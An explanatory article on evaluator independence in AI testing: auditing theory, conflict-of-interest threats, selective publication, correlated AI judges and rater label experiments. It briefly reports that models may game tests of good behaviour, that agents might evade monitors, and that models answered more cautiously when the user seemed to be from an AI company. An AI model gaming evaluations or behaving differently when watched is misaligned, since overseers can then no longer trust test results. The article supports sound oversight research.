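# Evaluator independence and familiarity bias in judging AI systems

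## Who judges AI systems, and what independence means

AI evaluation means testing an AI model, or a product built on one, to find out what it can do and what harm it might cause. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model, and governments and customers often have little other evidence about it. An evaluator is any person, organisation or AI model that judges a system in this way. The developer is the company that built the system. Much of the public argument is about the developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose systems that perform at or near the best current level.

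The UK government's AI Security Institute, which examines frontier models before and after release, says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science of testing them is too immature for an outside evaluation to certify a system as safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there is no settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model scores well on a test of its good behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game the test. Where there is no established method, evaluators have to rely on their own judgment, so anything that sways them can sway the result.

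Evaluator independence became a pressing matter in the autumn of 2026, when leading US developers promised to let outsiders check them. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that on 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that frontier developers take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI made a similar promise, but its pilot programme appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year, with no date by which the auditors must finish. Kalkar,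 Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) complain in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers still largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees, though some of the group work for evaluation bodies and so have a stake in the matter.

### The kinds of evaluator

Evaluators make two broad kinds of judgment. A capability judgment concerns what a system can do. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A safety judgment concerns how likely a system is to cause harm, given the protections around it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, covers the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic,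 Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. The two judgments can differ, because a model may know how to help with a cyberattack but reliably refuse to do it.

Seven kinds of evaluator make most of these judgments. The examples below are typical questions for each.

| Evaluator | What it usually judges | A capability question | A safety question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Models in training and before release | Does the new model write better code than the last one? | Is the risk low enough to release it? |
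| Contracted firm | Whatever the contract covers | Can the model do the routine work of a bank clerk? | Does the company follow its own safety procedures? |
| Non-profit | Frontier models and developers' claims about them | How long a software task can the model finish alone? | Could agents inside the company evade their monitors? |
| Government institute | Dangers to the public and to national security | Can an agent break into a target computer and find a hidden file? | How much effort does it take to defeat the safeguards? |
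| Academic | Test methods, and uses or groups that others neglect | How well does the model work in Kiswahili? | Does it treat some groups of users worse than others? |
| Ordinary user or paid rater | Single answers, or pairs of answers | Which of two answers solves the problem better? | Is this reply harmful? |
| AI judge | Very large numbers of outputs | Does this chemistry answer meet the marking scheme? | Did the model comply with a harmful request? |

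In practice, a single evaluation can combine different kinds of judges. The AI Security Institute uses language models to grade many open-ended answers with rubrics written by subject experts, and it calibrates these "autograders" against human experts' scores. A government evaluation can therefore include an AI judge, along with any biases that judge has.

A third-party evaluator is neither the developer nor part of it. The term doesn't specify who pays the evaluator or what it examines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for rigorous outside assessment of AI companies, would allow for-profit firms as well as non-profits to do this work. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, made in a February 2026 report, that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. A reviewer of such an argument starts from the developer's framing of the problem, while an evaluator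 running its own tests can choose a different one.

### Three sources of bias, and two senses of "familiarity"

Ties to the developer, prior exposure to the model, or assumptions shared with the people who made it may bias an evaluator. Each can be present without the others.

An evaluator's ties to a developer include fees, shares, a former job, friendships, and access that the developer can withdraw. A tie becomes a conflict of interest when it gives the evaluator a reason to prefer one result. Prior exposure is earlier use or knowledge of the model itself, and an evaluator can have it without any ties to the developer. For example, someone who has worked with one company's chatbot for a year has expectations of the next version, and may forgive a mistake they would hold against an unfamiliar system.

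Kalkar and colleagues treat political and ideological conflicts as harder to identify than financial ones, which seems right, since a worldview, unlike a shareholding, usually leaves no record. If evaluators and developers trained in the same places and worry about the same dangers, their shared assumptions may lead them all to leave the same danger untested, even if no money changes hands. Kalkar and colleagues also object that plans for independent verification concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models and give little attention to everyday harms in the places where people use AI. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some third-party evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people worry about AI catastrophe.

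"Familiarity" can mean knowing the model or knowing its makers. Auditors use the word in the second sense, for closeness to the people they audit. In experiments on raters, the first sense matters more. An embedded evaluator is likely to acquire both kinds at once, which makes it hard to say afterwards which one influenced a judgment.

Both kinds also bring knowledge. The AI Security Institute says a model's measured ability depends heavily on "elicitation", the work of finding the prompts, settings and software tools that bring out its best performance. An evaluator who does not know a model well may fail to find what it can do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people at the companies above all, because a million documents leave them as helpless as none. He is also a sharp critic of embedding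 auditors with staff.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define an evaluation as independent when the evaluators can use their own judgment about methods and meaning, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure. A supplier of computing power, test data or access to the model can shape a study even if it has no ownership stake. Adan and colleagues also require that the evaluator can run and repeat the tests and sustain the work over time.

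One example is a 2025 joint exercise by government institutes. Kenya's institute built test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. The published record does not show that Kenya ran the models. Kenyan staff received credit as co-authors, but that does not mean they controlled the evaluation.

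The standard vocabulary for an evaluator's state of mind comes from accountancy. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) maintains a code of ethics that, by its own count, more than 130 jurisdictions adopt, use or refer to. The code divides independence in two. Independence in fact, which IESBA calls independence of mind, is a state of mind in which the auditor reaches a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

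An evaluator who owns shares in a developer but judges it honestly has independence of mind but not independence in appearance. The reverse is true of an evaluator who has no visible ties to the company but goes easy on it out of private admiration. Outsiders cannot inspect an evaluator's state of mind, so rules tend to address appearances. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also excludes evaluators who hold equity in the company. Such rules remove one reason for bias but leave others, such as admiration for the company.

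The imagined third party in IESBA's test need not be an accountant, but knows enough to assess the conclusion impartially and weighs all the facts that the accountant knows or could reasonably be expected to know. In AI evaluation, many of the relevant facts are trade secrets or security risks, and a developer may hold a redaction right, a contractual right to remove confidential material from the evaluator's report. Real outsiders then have much less information than the imagined third party when they judge whether an evaluator appears independent.

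### Five threats to independence

IESBA's *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2021) sorts the circumstances that can compromise an accountant into five categories of threat and applies the same five to independence. The definitions apply to AI with little change.

A self-interest threat arises when a financial or other interest may improperly influence judgment. A testing firm that earns most of its income from one developer, and hopes to win next year's contract, faces this threat whenever a result is unfavorable to that developer.

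A self-review threat is the risk that people will not properly assess their own or their colleagues' earlier work when they rely on it for a new judgment. The AI Security Institute gives developers feedback on attacks that get past their safeguards, so that the developers can strengthen them. This feedback is useful, but an evaluator that later tests the improved safeguards is partly assessing its own advice.

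An advocacy threat arises when someone promotes a client's position so far that objectivity suffers. For example, a non-profit might urge legislators to copy one developer's safety policy and later have to report whether the policy works. An unfavourable finding would then embarrass the non-profit as well as the developer.

The familiarity threat is the risk that a long or close relationship will leave an auditor too sympathetic to the client or too accepting of its work. Chiodo describes an embedded auditor who has a badge and a desk and joins the staff for Friday night drinks, until the employees have become "almost your friends". In the same article, Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works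 from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the disclosure and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. The disclosure establishes that the ties exist, but not whether they have changed any finding. Chiodo and Edwards are warning of an effect that no one has measured at an AI company.

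Finally, an intimidation threat exists when actual or perceived pressure deters someone from acting objectively. Adan and colleagues point to earlier work on researchers who risk losing access or facing legal action for probing AI models. An evaluator who knows of such cases may soften a report even if nobody has made an explicit threat.

One arrangement can create several threats at once. An embedded evaluator on a developer's payroll would have reason to protect their pay and please their colleagues, and the company could cancel their access pass. Under IESBA's scheme, an accountant who identifies a threat must judge whether it is at an acceptable level and, if it is not, remove its cause, apply safeguards or give up the work.

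The five categories fit ties to the developer much better than they fit the other two sources of bias. Prior exposure to a product and shared assumptions have no categories of their own, though self-review comes close to the first. IESBA deals with them elsewhere in the code, in a list of biases that affect professional judgment. Prior exposure can lead to selective perception, in which expectations influence what a person sees, and confirmation bias, in which a person gives more weight to evidence that fits an existing belief. Groupthink, in which a group decides without critical reasoning or considering alternatives, is closer to the problem of shared assumptions. An evaluator could pass every check for financial and personal ties and still have all three biases.

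### Bias and random error

Not every wrong judgment is a biased one. Raters get tired, a model gives a different answer on a second try, and two competent experts disagree about a borderline case. Errors of this sort fall on both sides of the truth. A bias pushes judgments the same way each time. In the simplest model, a score is the sum of three parts:

x = q + b + e

Here x is the score, q the true quality, b the bias and e a random error that averages zero over many judgments.

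Suppose a model deserves 70 points out of 100, but every rater adds 5 because the company is famous, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10. A single rater might well give 64 or 87. The average of 100 independent raters would be close to 75, with a standard deviation of about 1 point (10 divided by the square root of 100). Adding raters greatly reduces the random error but doesn't change the bias, so the average looks precise even though it is about 5 points too high.

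Real evaluations suffer from both chance and shared bias. In expert red teaming, where specialists try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, the AI Security Institute says it usually tests each scenario only once, so chance can greatly affect the results. Calibrating an autograder against human experts can bring its scores closer to theirs, but it won't remove any bias the experts share.

Systematic error can also come from how a model responds to its evaluator. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An evaluator whom a model identifies as an AI company employee might therefore accurately record behaviour that ordinary users would not see.

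Evaluator bias can hurt a developer as well as help it, though discussions of conflict of interest tend to assume that it helps. A rival company has a reason to find fault, a rater who disliked the last version may mark down the next, and an evaluator who expects catastrophe may read ambiguous evidence as alarming. The same error can help or hurt depending on how the result is used. An inflated capability score can help a developer advertise its model, but in a safety review it can work against the developer, because a finding of dangerous capability may oblige the company to add safeguards or delay a release. In that setting, understating the model's abilities would help the developer.

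## Theory: how ties, selection and shared errors can bias a judgment

Economists and psychologists have proposed several ways a judgment can be too favourable. Some involve a calculating evaluator, and others involve one who is trying hard to be fair. Selective publication can make results look too favourable even when no evaluator is biased.

### Repeat business

The simplest account assumes that an evaluator knows the truth and works out whether telling it pays. An unfavourable finding may cost the evaluator future work or access. A softened finding may come to light and cost it other clients. Let V be the value of the future relationship, d the extra chance of losing it after an honest report, L the loss if outsiders discover the softening, and p the chance that they do. The evaluator softens the finding when

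d × V > p × L

Suppose a testing firm expects $2 million of future profit from one developer, and reporting bad results honestly would raise the chance of losing that profit by 30 percentage points. Honesty then costs the firm $600,000 on average. If a softened report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would destroy $8 million of other business, the expected penalty is only $400,000, so the firm softens its report. With $15 million of other business at stake, the expected penalty rises to $750,000, and the firm is better off reporting honestly.

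The best-known account of how ties can bias a judgment comes from auditing. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, linked the quality of an audit to the size of the firm that carries it out. Simunic and Stein (1986) explain the reasoning in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. Auditors learn a client's business, so later audits cost less than the first. Firms competing for a new client bid below cost and recover the loss from later fees that exceed their costs. A client can threaten to take those later fees away. But the auditor earns similar fees from its other clients and could lose them too if someone catches it misreporting. A large firm has more of these fees to lose, so it should be harder to pressure. For the same reason, Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, treats spreading income over many clients as the key private safeguard.

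Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that the learning curve existed, and that it was extreme to assume that an auditor caught cheating loses every other client. They also thought that prison and the loss of a licence would outweigh any fee for an auditor tempted to hide a known error. This last objection is weaker for AI evaluators, who have no comparable licence to lose and often work with ambiguous evidence.

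AI auditors also have less protection from spreading their income across many clients, because there are few frontier developers. Other professions start to worry when one client supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, and *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that AI auditors may find it hard to stay below such a threshold. It adds that fixing the fee in advance doesn't solve the problem if the auditor suspects that future work or access depends on the findings. A non-profit that takes no money can therefore still have a large V if it wants future access. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes the same incentive wherever third-party evaluators need continuing demand from the companies they evaluate.

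If the model is right, leniency should rise with an evaluator's dependence on one developer and fall as exposure becomes more likely. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that auditors reported more conservatively on larger clients, which is hard to reconcile with a version of the model that counts only fees. The full inequality can explain this finding, since the collapse of a large client does more damage to its auditor's reputation. But because the model can explain both leniency and severity, neither result supports it unless V and L are measured separately.

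### Publishing the best of several

A developer can also get a flattering result without influencing anyone, by commissioning several evaluations and publishing the best. Suppose five evaluators test the same model, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The average of all five is unbiased. The highest of n results, however, overstates the truth on average by

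σ × ∫ z · n · φ(z) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the standard normal density, Φ is its cumulative probability, and the integral runs over all values of z. For five evaluators this comes to 1.16σ. If the model's true score is 70 and σ is 4 points, the published score will average about 74.7. It will exceed the truth 97% of the time, because it falls short only when all five evaluators err on the low side. With ten evaluators the overstatement is 1.54σ, and with twenty it is 1.87σ. If the test measures danger, the developer would publish the lowest result, and the same arithmetic would understate the risk.

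The overstatement assumes that someone chooses after seeing the results and that the evaluators' errors differ. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so five evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 give 0.82σ. If all the evaluators make the same error, the developer's choice among them adds no overstatement.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates this kind of selection in a market of six AI developers, with language models making the companies' decisions. In one version, developers could pay the evaluator for up to ten submissions a round, and paying customers received early information about how new benchmarks would weight different skills. In two 40-round runs, the gap between published scores and users' satisfaction was 0.011 and 0.008 wider than in matching runs without these services. Two runs of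 a stylised market can suggest the direction of an effect but not its size, and they cannot separate the effect of choosing the best submission from that of early information.

If results are selected for publication, published scores should be better than unpublished ones for the same model, and this gap should grow with the number of attempts. Repeat tests should give lower scores, closer to the model's true performance. A complete register of commissioned evaluations that showed no gap would rule out selection. Without a register, an outsider who sees one good score cannot tell whether there were other scores that went unpublished.

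### Motivated reasoning

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that deliberate corruption is probably the exception, and that most auditors who go easy on a client believe what they sign. People with a stake in a conclusion concentrate on the evidence for it and look for flaws in the evidence against it, without noticing that they treat the two differently.

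A small difference in how an evaluator treats evidence can have a large effect. Suppose two evaluators start at even odds on whether a model is dangerous, then see two test results. One result is three times as likely if the model is safe, and the other is three times as likely if it is dangerous. The first evaluator is impartial and stays at 50%. The second hopes the model is safe, examines the alarming test more closely, finds some real weaknesses in its method, and counts it at 1.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. The second evaluator's estimate of danger falls to 33% after this pair of results and 6% after four such pairs, even though they have told no lies and can defend each criticism.

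Moore and colleagues expect the bias to build over time. In their example, an auditor approves an accounting practice at the edge of the rules. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would cast doubt on the earlier approval. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, and by the fourth the auditor and client are hiding it together. The threat of a lawsuit is remote and uncertain, whereas the auditor meets the client's staff every day. Even in a firm with many clients, a partner's career may depend on one account.

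If this is right, even honest people cannot correct the bias, because they are unaware of it. An auditor's sincere assurance of independence is then poor evidence that the auditor is independent. When a tie is disclosed, readers still don't know how far to discount the finding, and Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which people followed advice they knew to be slanted. Advisers may also slant their advice more once they have disclosed a conflict, perhaps because they feel the reader has been warned. Moore and colleagues therefore want to change the auditor's situation, for instance with a fixed term during which the client cannot dismiss the auditor.

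The absence of incriminating emails is not evidence for the theory. Its proponents say investigators should not expect to find any, since nobody intends any wrong, but honest auditing would leave none either. The theory needs predictions of its own, and the most useful is that a self-deceived evaluator will be wrong in private as well as in public, even when paid for accuracy, while one who knowingly shades a public report should answer accurately in private. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports that private judgments shifted along with public ones. The theory also implies that bias should be greatest where evidence is ambiguous, and that lapses should develop gradually.

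Critics have questioned whether the theory justifies reform. *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (Nelson, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues, 2006) replies to one of them, summarising his position as trusting the profession and collecting more data before changing the system. The paper argues that doing nothing carries the greater risk. That judgment can be sound even if the evidence on the size of the bias is incomplete.

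### Familiar things and first numbers

Prior exposure can bias an evaluator who has no stake in the result. One reason is that familiar things are easier to process, and people can mistake this ease, called fluency, for truth or quality. A rater who uses one chatbot every day may find its layout and phrasing clearer than a rival's, even when the content is equally good.

Suppose two answers deserve the same mark, but raters give the one in a familiar style an extra quarter of a point. If random error gives the difference between their marks a standard deviation of one point, the familiar answer will win about 60% of comparisons instead of 50%. Hiding the developer's name won't necessarily help, because the style is still there. A better test would be to randomly assign some raters to use a model for several weeks before judging it. If they then rated its answers no higher than newcomers did,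 fluency would not explain a preference for familiar models. A similar question arises for AI judges that favour outputs from their own model family.

Anchoring works through a number or a claim that the evaluator meets first. In a simple version, the final estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × anchor + (1 − w) × own evidence

If a developer puts the chance of some failure at 10%, the evaluator's own tests point to 30%, and the weight w on the developer's figure is 0.4, the evaluator will report 22%. Giving the developer's figure some weight may be reasonable, since it can contain real information, but w becomes a bias when it is larger than that information justifies. An experimenter can test for anchoring by giving evaluators arbitrary starting figures, which should get no weight, and checking whether their estimates move toward those figures.

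Auditors approve or reject accounts that their clients have prepared. Moore and colleagues cite evidence that people are more willing to accept a self-serving proposal from someone else than to make one themselves, and they recommend that auditors produce independent assessments. A reviewer of a developer's safety argument is in a similar position.

### Errors that judges share

Using several judges is an obvious remedy for one judge's quirks, but it works only as far as their errors differ. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The sum of n errors then contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

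σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If ten judges' errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ = 0.5, the variance of their average score is 0.55σ². For n independent judges it would be σ²/n, so the ten are equivalent to 1/0.55, or about 1.8, independent judges. In general, this effective number is n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand judges are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Any constant bias that all the judges share adds further error.

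Correlated errors make a second evaluator less useful in a safety check. If two evaluators each miss 10% of dangerous models and their misses are independent, 1% of dangerous models will get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% will get past both.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured such correlations among nine AI models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Questions that were hard for everyone explained only a small part of this shortfall. The human majority may have been wrong on some questions,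 which would make the models' errors look more alike than they are. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, which imply that a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.0 and 1.4 independent judges, respectively.

A low effective number doesn't mean a panel is inaccurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers:

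| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The three frontier models came from different companies, yet they shared far more of their errors than the open-weight models did. They still gave the best verdicts because each made few mistakes. The effective number measures how much extra confidence agreement should bring, which here is very little. Ignoring shared errors can mislead. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that treated every vote as separate evidence found a significant difference between two sets of answers, while a test that allowed for shared errors did not.

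For human evaluators, the shared-error account predicts that organisations with similar staff and methods will miss the same dangers more often than their individual miss rates would imply if their errors were independent. If these joint misses were no more common than that, agreement between such organisations would be as informative as agreement between independent ones.

### What leniency costs the reader

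Someone who relies on an evaluation usually sees only whether the model passed. Suppose 20% of models are unsafe and an evaluator clears 95% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 760 safe ones pass. A strict evaluator clears 10% of the 200 unsafe models, so 20 of them pass too. The chance that a model with a pass is unsafe is

20 / (20 + 760) = 2.6%

A lenient evaluator who clears 40% of the unsafe models passes 80 of them, and the chance that a passed model is unsafe rises to 80/840, or 9.5%. A pass is then much weaker evidence of safety, but outsiders would have trouble noticing because the overall pass rate rises only from 78% to 84%.

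Simunic and Stein make a similar calculation for company accounts. They assume that investors who expect errors protect themselves by offering worse terms. To set those terms well, investors need to know how strict the auditor is, but they cannot watch the audit, so they rely on the auditor's name. If readers of AI evaluations believed that half of all passes came from strict evaluators and half from lenient ones, they would estimate the risk after a pass at about 6%, which would give strict evaluators too little credit and lenient ones too much.

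### The case for closeness

The Bayes calculation gives the same answer whatever the evaluator's reason for clearing an unsafe model. If an outsider passes 40% of unsafe models out of ignorance, the risk that a passed model is unsafe is 9.5%, the same as if an insider passes 40% out of loyalty. The strongest argument for using evaluators with close ties to the developer is that ignorance may be a bigger problem than loyalty.

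*Frontier AI Auditing* describes a basic level of audit in which auditors largely take the company's word. At this level, they cannot detect undisclosed systems, or differences between what the documents describe and what staff do. Evaluators may need a version of a model without its safeguards to find out how dangerous it could be if they failed, and only the developer can supply that version. Access to incident reports, decision logs and interviews with staff can also help evaluators work out where to look.

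A lack of skill can also bias a judgment. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that much of the expertise and data needed to build evaluations is in the private sector, and that drawing out a model's abilities by hand can take repeated attempts specific to that model. Interpreting a result may also require detailed knowledge of how the test was built. An outsider who lacks this knowledge may keep missing dangerous abilities, and so err consistently in the developer's favour despite having no ties to it.

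DeAngelo combines the two concerns by defining audit quality as the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a problem and report it. Suppose an outsider finds 50% of unsafe models and reports them all, while an embedded evaluator finds 80% and reports four-fifths of those. The embedded evaluator then reports 64% of all unsafe models, more than the outsider. The outsider would do better if the embedded evaluator reported fewer than 62.5% of the unsafe models it found. Simunic and Stein thought that auditors differ mainly in their ability to discover errors, while Moore and colleagues worry more about what closeness does to judgment. The choice between an insider and an outsider depends on how large each effect is.

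People in auditing have had this argument over rotation, the practice of replacing auditors after a set time. Opponents say a new auditor doesn't know the client well enough. Moore and colleagues reply that a cosy relationship is at least as dangerous, though they acknowledge that studies of compulsory rotation have mixed results.

Evaluators can get some of the benefits of closeness without ties to the developer. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could require developers to give outside evaluators access to models, and someone other than the developer could pay for the work. Knowledge that comes from talking to staff every day is harder for outsiders to get. A fair test would vary access and ties separately, on models with known faults. If closeness helps by giving evaluators more knowledge, those with deep access should find more of the faults regardless of who pays them.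 If outsiders with ordinary access found just as many, the case for embedding evaluators would be much weaker.

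## Experiments on people who rate AI systems

No published experiment appears to have given some professional evaluators a tie to a developer, or months of earlier use of its model, and compared their verdicts with those of colleagues who had neither. Most existing experiments recruit paid online participants and vary something easier to control, such as what people hear about a model or whose name is on a text. These participants seldom work from a detailed rubric, and they have minutes to reach a judgment, while professionals have days or weeks. Their ratings can still show which influences are strong enough to worry about, and a few studies of skilled people give some idea of how much expertise helps.

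### Telling people what to expect

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of an expectation effect, a change in a rating caused by what the rater believed beforehand. They recruited 162 US participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and gave each participant one of six language models to work with. Three were GPT models from OpenAI and three were Claude models from Anthropic. Each family had a bottom, middle and top tier, running from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.

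Before starting, participants read a landing page that named a model from their assigned family and compared its reasoning, speed and creativity with those of the family's other models. The page did not always describe the model they then used. The researchers paired every real tier with every advertised tier, with nine people in each of the 18 combinations. Of the participants, 54 read an accurate page, 54 read about a better model than the one they got (the "oversold" group), and 54 read about a worse one (the "undersold" group).

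Everyone then did three tasks with the chatbot: recreating a target image, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and turning sets of letters into funny acronyms. The best submission for each task earned $10. Participants rated the model before and after the session on two questionnaires, one about its usefulness and ease of use and the other about its intelligence. The average ratings before use were:

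| Landing page | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold the model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold the model | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The oversold group rated the model's intelligence 0.67 points higher than the undersold group did, a gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Most of that gap came from underselling, since undersold participants rated the model 0.54 points below the accurate group, while oversold participants rated it only 0.13 points above, which could easily be chance. Morabito and colleagues report six comparisons of ratings before use and do not correct their p-values for the number of tests they ran. A simple, strict correction is to multiply each p-value by six. The intelligence gap is still significant after this correction (p rises from 0.0009 to about 0.005), but the usefulness gap is not (p rises from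 0.029 to 0.17).

After the tasks, undersold participants raised their ratings and oversold participants lowered theirs, while ratings in the accurate group fell slightly. Participants revised their ratings more when the page's description differed more from the real model. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap narrowed but did not close. They plot the changes but do not tabulate the ratings after use or test the remaining gap, so its size is uncertain. Any remaining gap is more striking because two-thirds of the oversold group had used a bottom-tier model and two-thirds of the undersold group had used a top-tier one. If participants had relied on their experience instead of the description, the undersold group should have finished with the higher ratings.

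GPT-5 scored the quality of the submissions against a rubric. Each step up in the actual model's tier raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006). Each step up in framing, from undersold to accurate to oversold, raised it by 0.14, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). A sample of 162 is too small to rule out a modest effect of framing on quality.

The quality of a participant's submissions had almost no relation to the change in their rating of the model's usefulness (a standardised coefficient of −0.01) and a weak, non-significant relation to the change in their rating of its intelligence (0.11). Usefulness and intelligence ratings rose when the model met people's expectations (0.47 and 0.50, respectively) and when people grew more confident in working with it (0.47 and 0.36). Measurement may explain part of this contrast. Humour and persuasiveness are hard to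 score, and GPT-5's marks had an average correlation of only 0.30 with those of a human panel, whose members agreed with one another no better. Such noise would weaken any relation between measured quality and ratings. The reports about expectations and confidence came from the same person who gave the final rating, in the same session, which may have strengthened their relation to it.

The study manipulated participants' expectations, not their prior exposure. The researchers asked participants how often they used chatbots and how comfortable they were with them. The landing page's effect did not detectably vary with either answer, though the confidence intervals allow for a modest difference between frequent and occasional users. These questions were about chatbots in general, and the study did not measure participants' history with GPT-4 or their opinion of OpenAI.

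People's raised expectations of an AI system do not always last once they use it. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) tested sham AI assistance with mouse movements. Participants expected to do better with it, but after the task they rated it no differently from working without it. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Kosch and colleagues, which also raised expectations by telling people that an ordinary word-puzzle aid adapted to them. People can feel at once whether they are moving a mouse well, and this may correct a false expectation faster than an acronym task, where people can disagree about what is witty. Morabito and colleagues did see the largest differences in behaviour on the acronym task, but that task always came last, so time spent with the model could also explain them.

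A professional who counts how often an AI agent breaks into a target computer gets clear feedback of this kind. One who judges whether a developer's safety argument is convincing gets much less, and is probably more exposed to expectation effects. Expectations might also affect how an evaluator runs a test. On the acronym task, oversold participants sent short prompts in quick succession and submitted text closer to the model's own wording, while undersold participants wrote longer messages and built more on the model's replies. The two groups' results were equally good, but evaluators who draw out a model's abilities by hand must also decide how to prompt it and when to stop. Someone who expects a weak model might stop too early, though these experiments did not test this.

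### Changing the name on the output

Label experiments keep a piece of work the same and change only its stated author. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial anecdote in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write a counterpart to 30 of Queneau's versions in English translation. Then 556 people each judged five pairs, choosing the passage that better matched the intended style. One group saw no authors' names, another saw the true ones, and a third saw them swapped.

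People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time when they saw no names, 47.8% when they knew it was GPT-4's, and 61.5% when they believed a human had written it. Changing the label from GPT-4 to human thus raised GPT-4's share by 13.7 percentage points. A researcher would report that GPT-4 was slightly better at matching styles if they used the unlabelled ratings, but a draw if they used the correctly labelled ones. Some of the shift may reflect respect for a famous author, because the human label included Queneau's name. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels and found the same bias, but only in AI models. These models had also shown a larger shift than people in the main experiment.

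In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with rephrased text, news summaries and persuasive writing. Raters could not tell human from AI text without labels. With labels, they favoured text marked "Human Generated" by a preference score of more than 30%, even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

Other experiments found smaller effects or none. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco (2026) gave 254 people a story of about 200 words with a human label, an AI label or no author line. The labels did not systematically change average ratings, but they did change how much work people thought had gone into the story. Readers who liked AI were more willing to recommend a story with an AI label, so an average effect near zero can conceal biases in both directions. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey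 experiment, found that AI labels made people think content was less accurate but had few wider effects.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that the bias extends beyond matters of taste to people's judgments of whether a comment's reasoning was sound, which were also swayed by labels giving its source. The labels swayed people more than they swayed language models, the reverse of what Haverals and Martin found for literary style.

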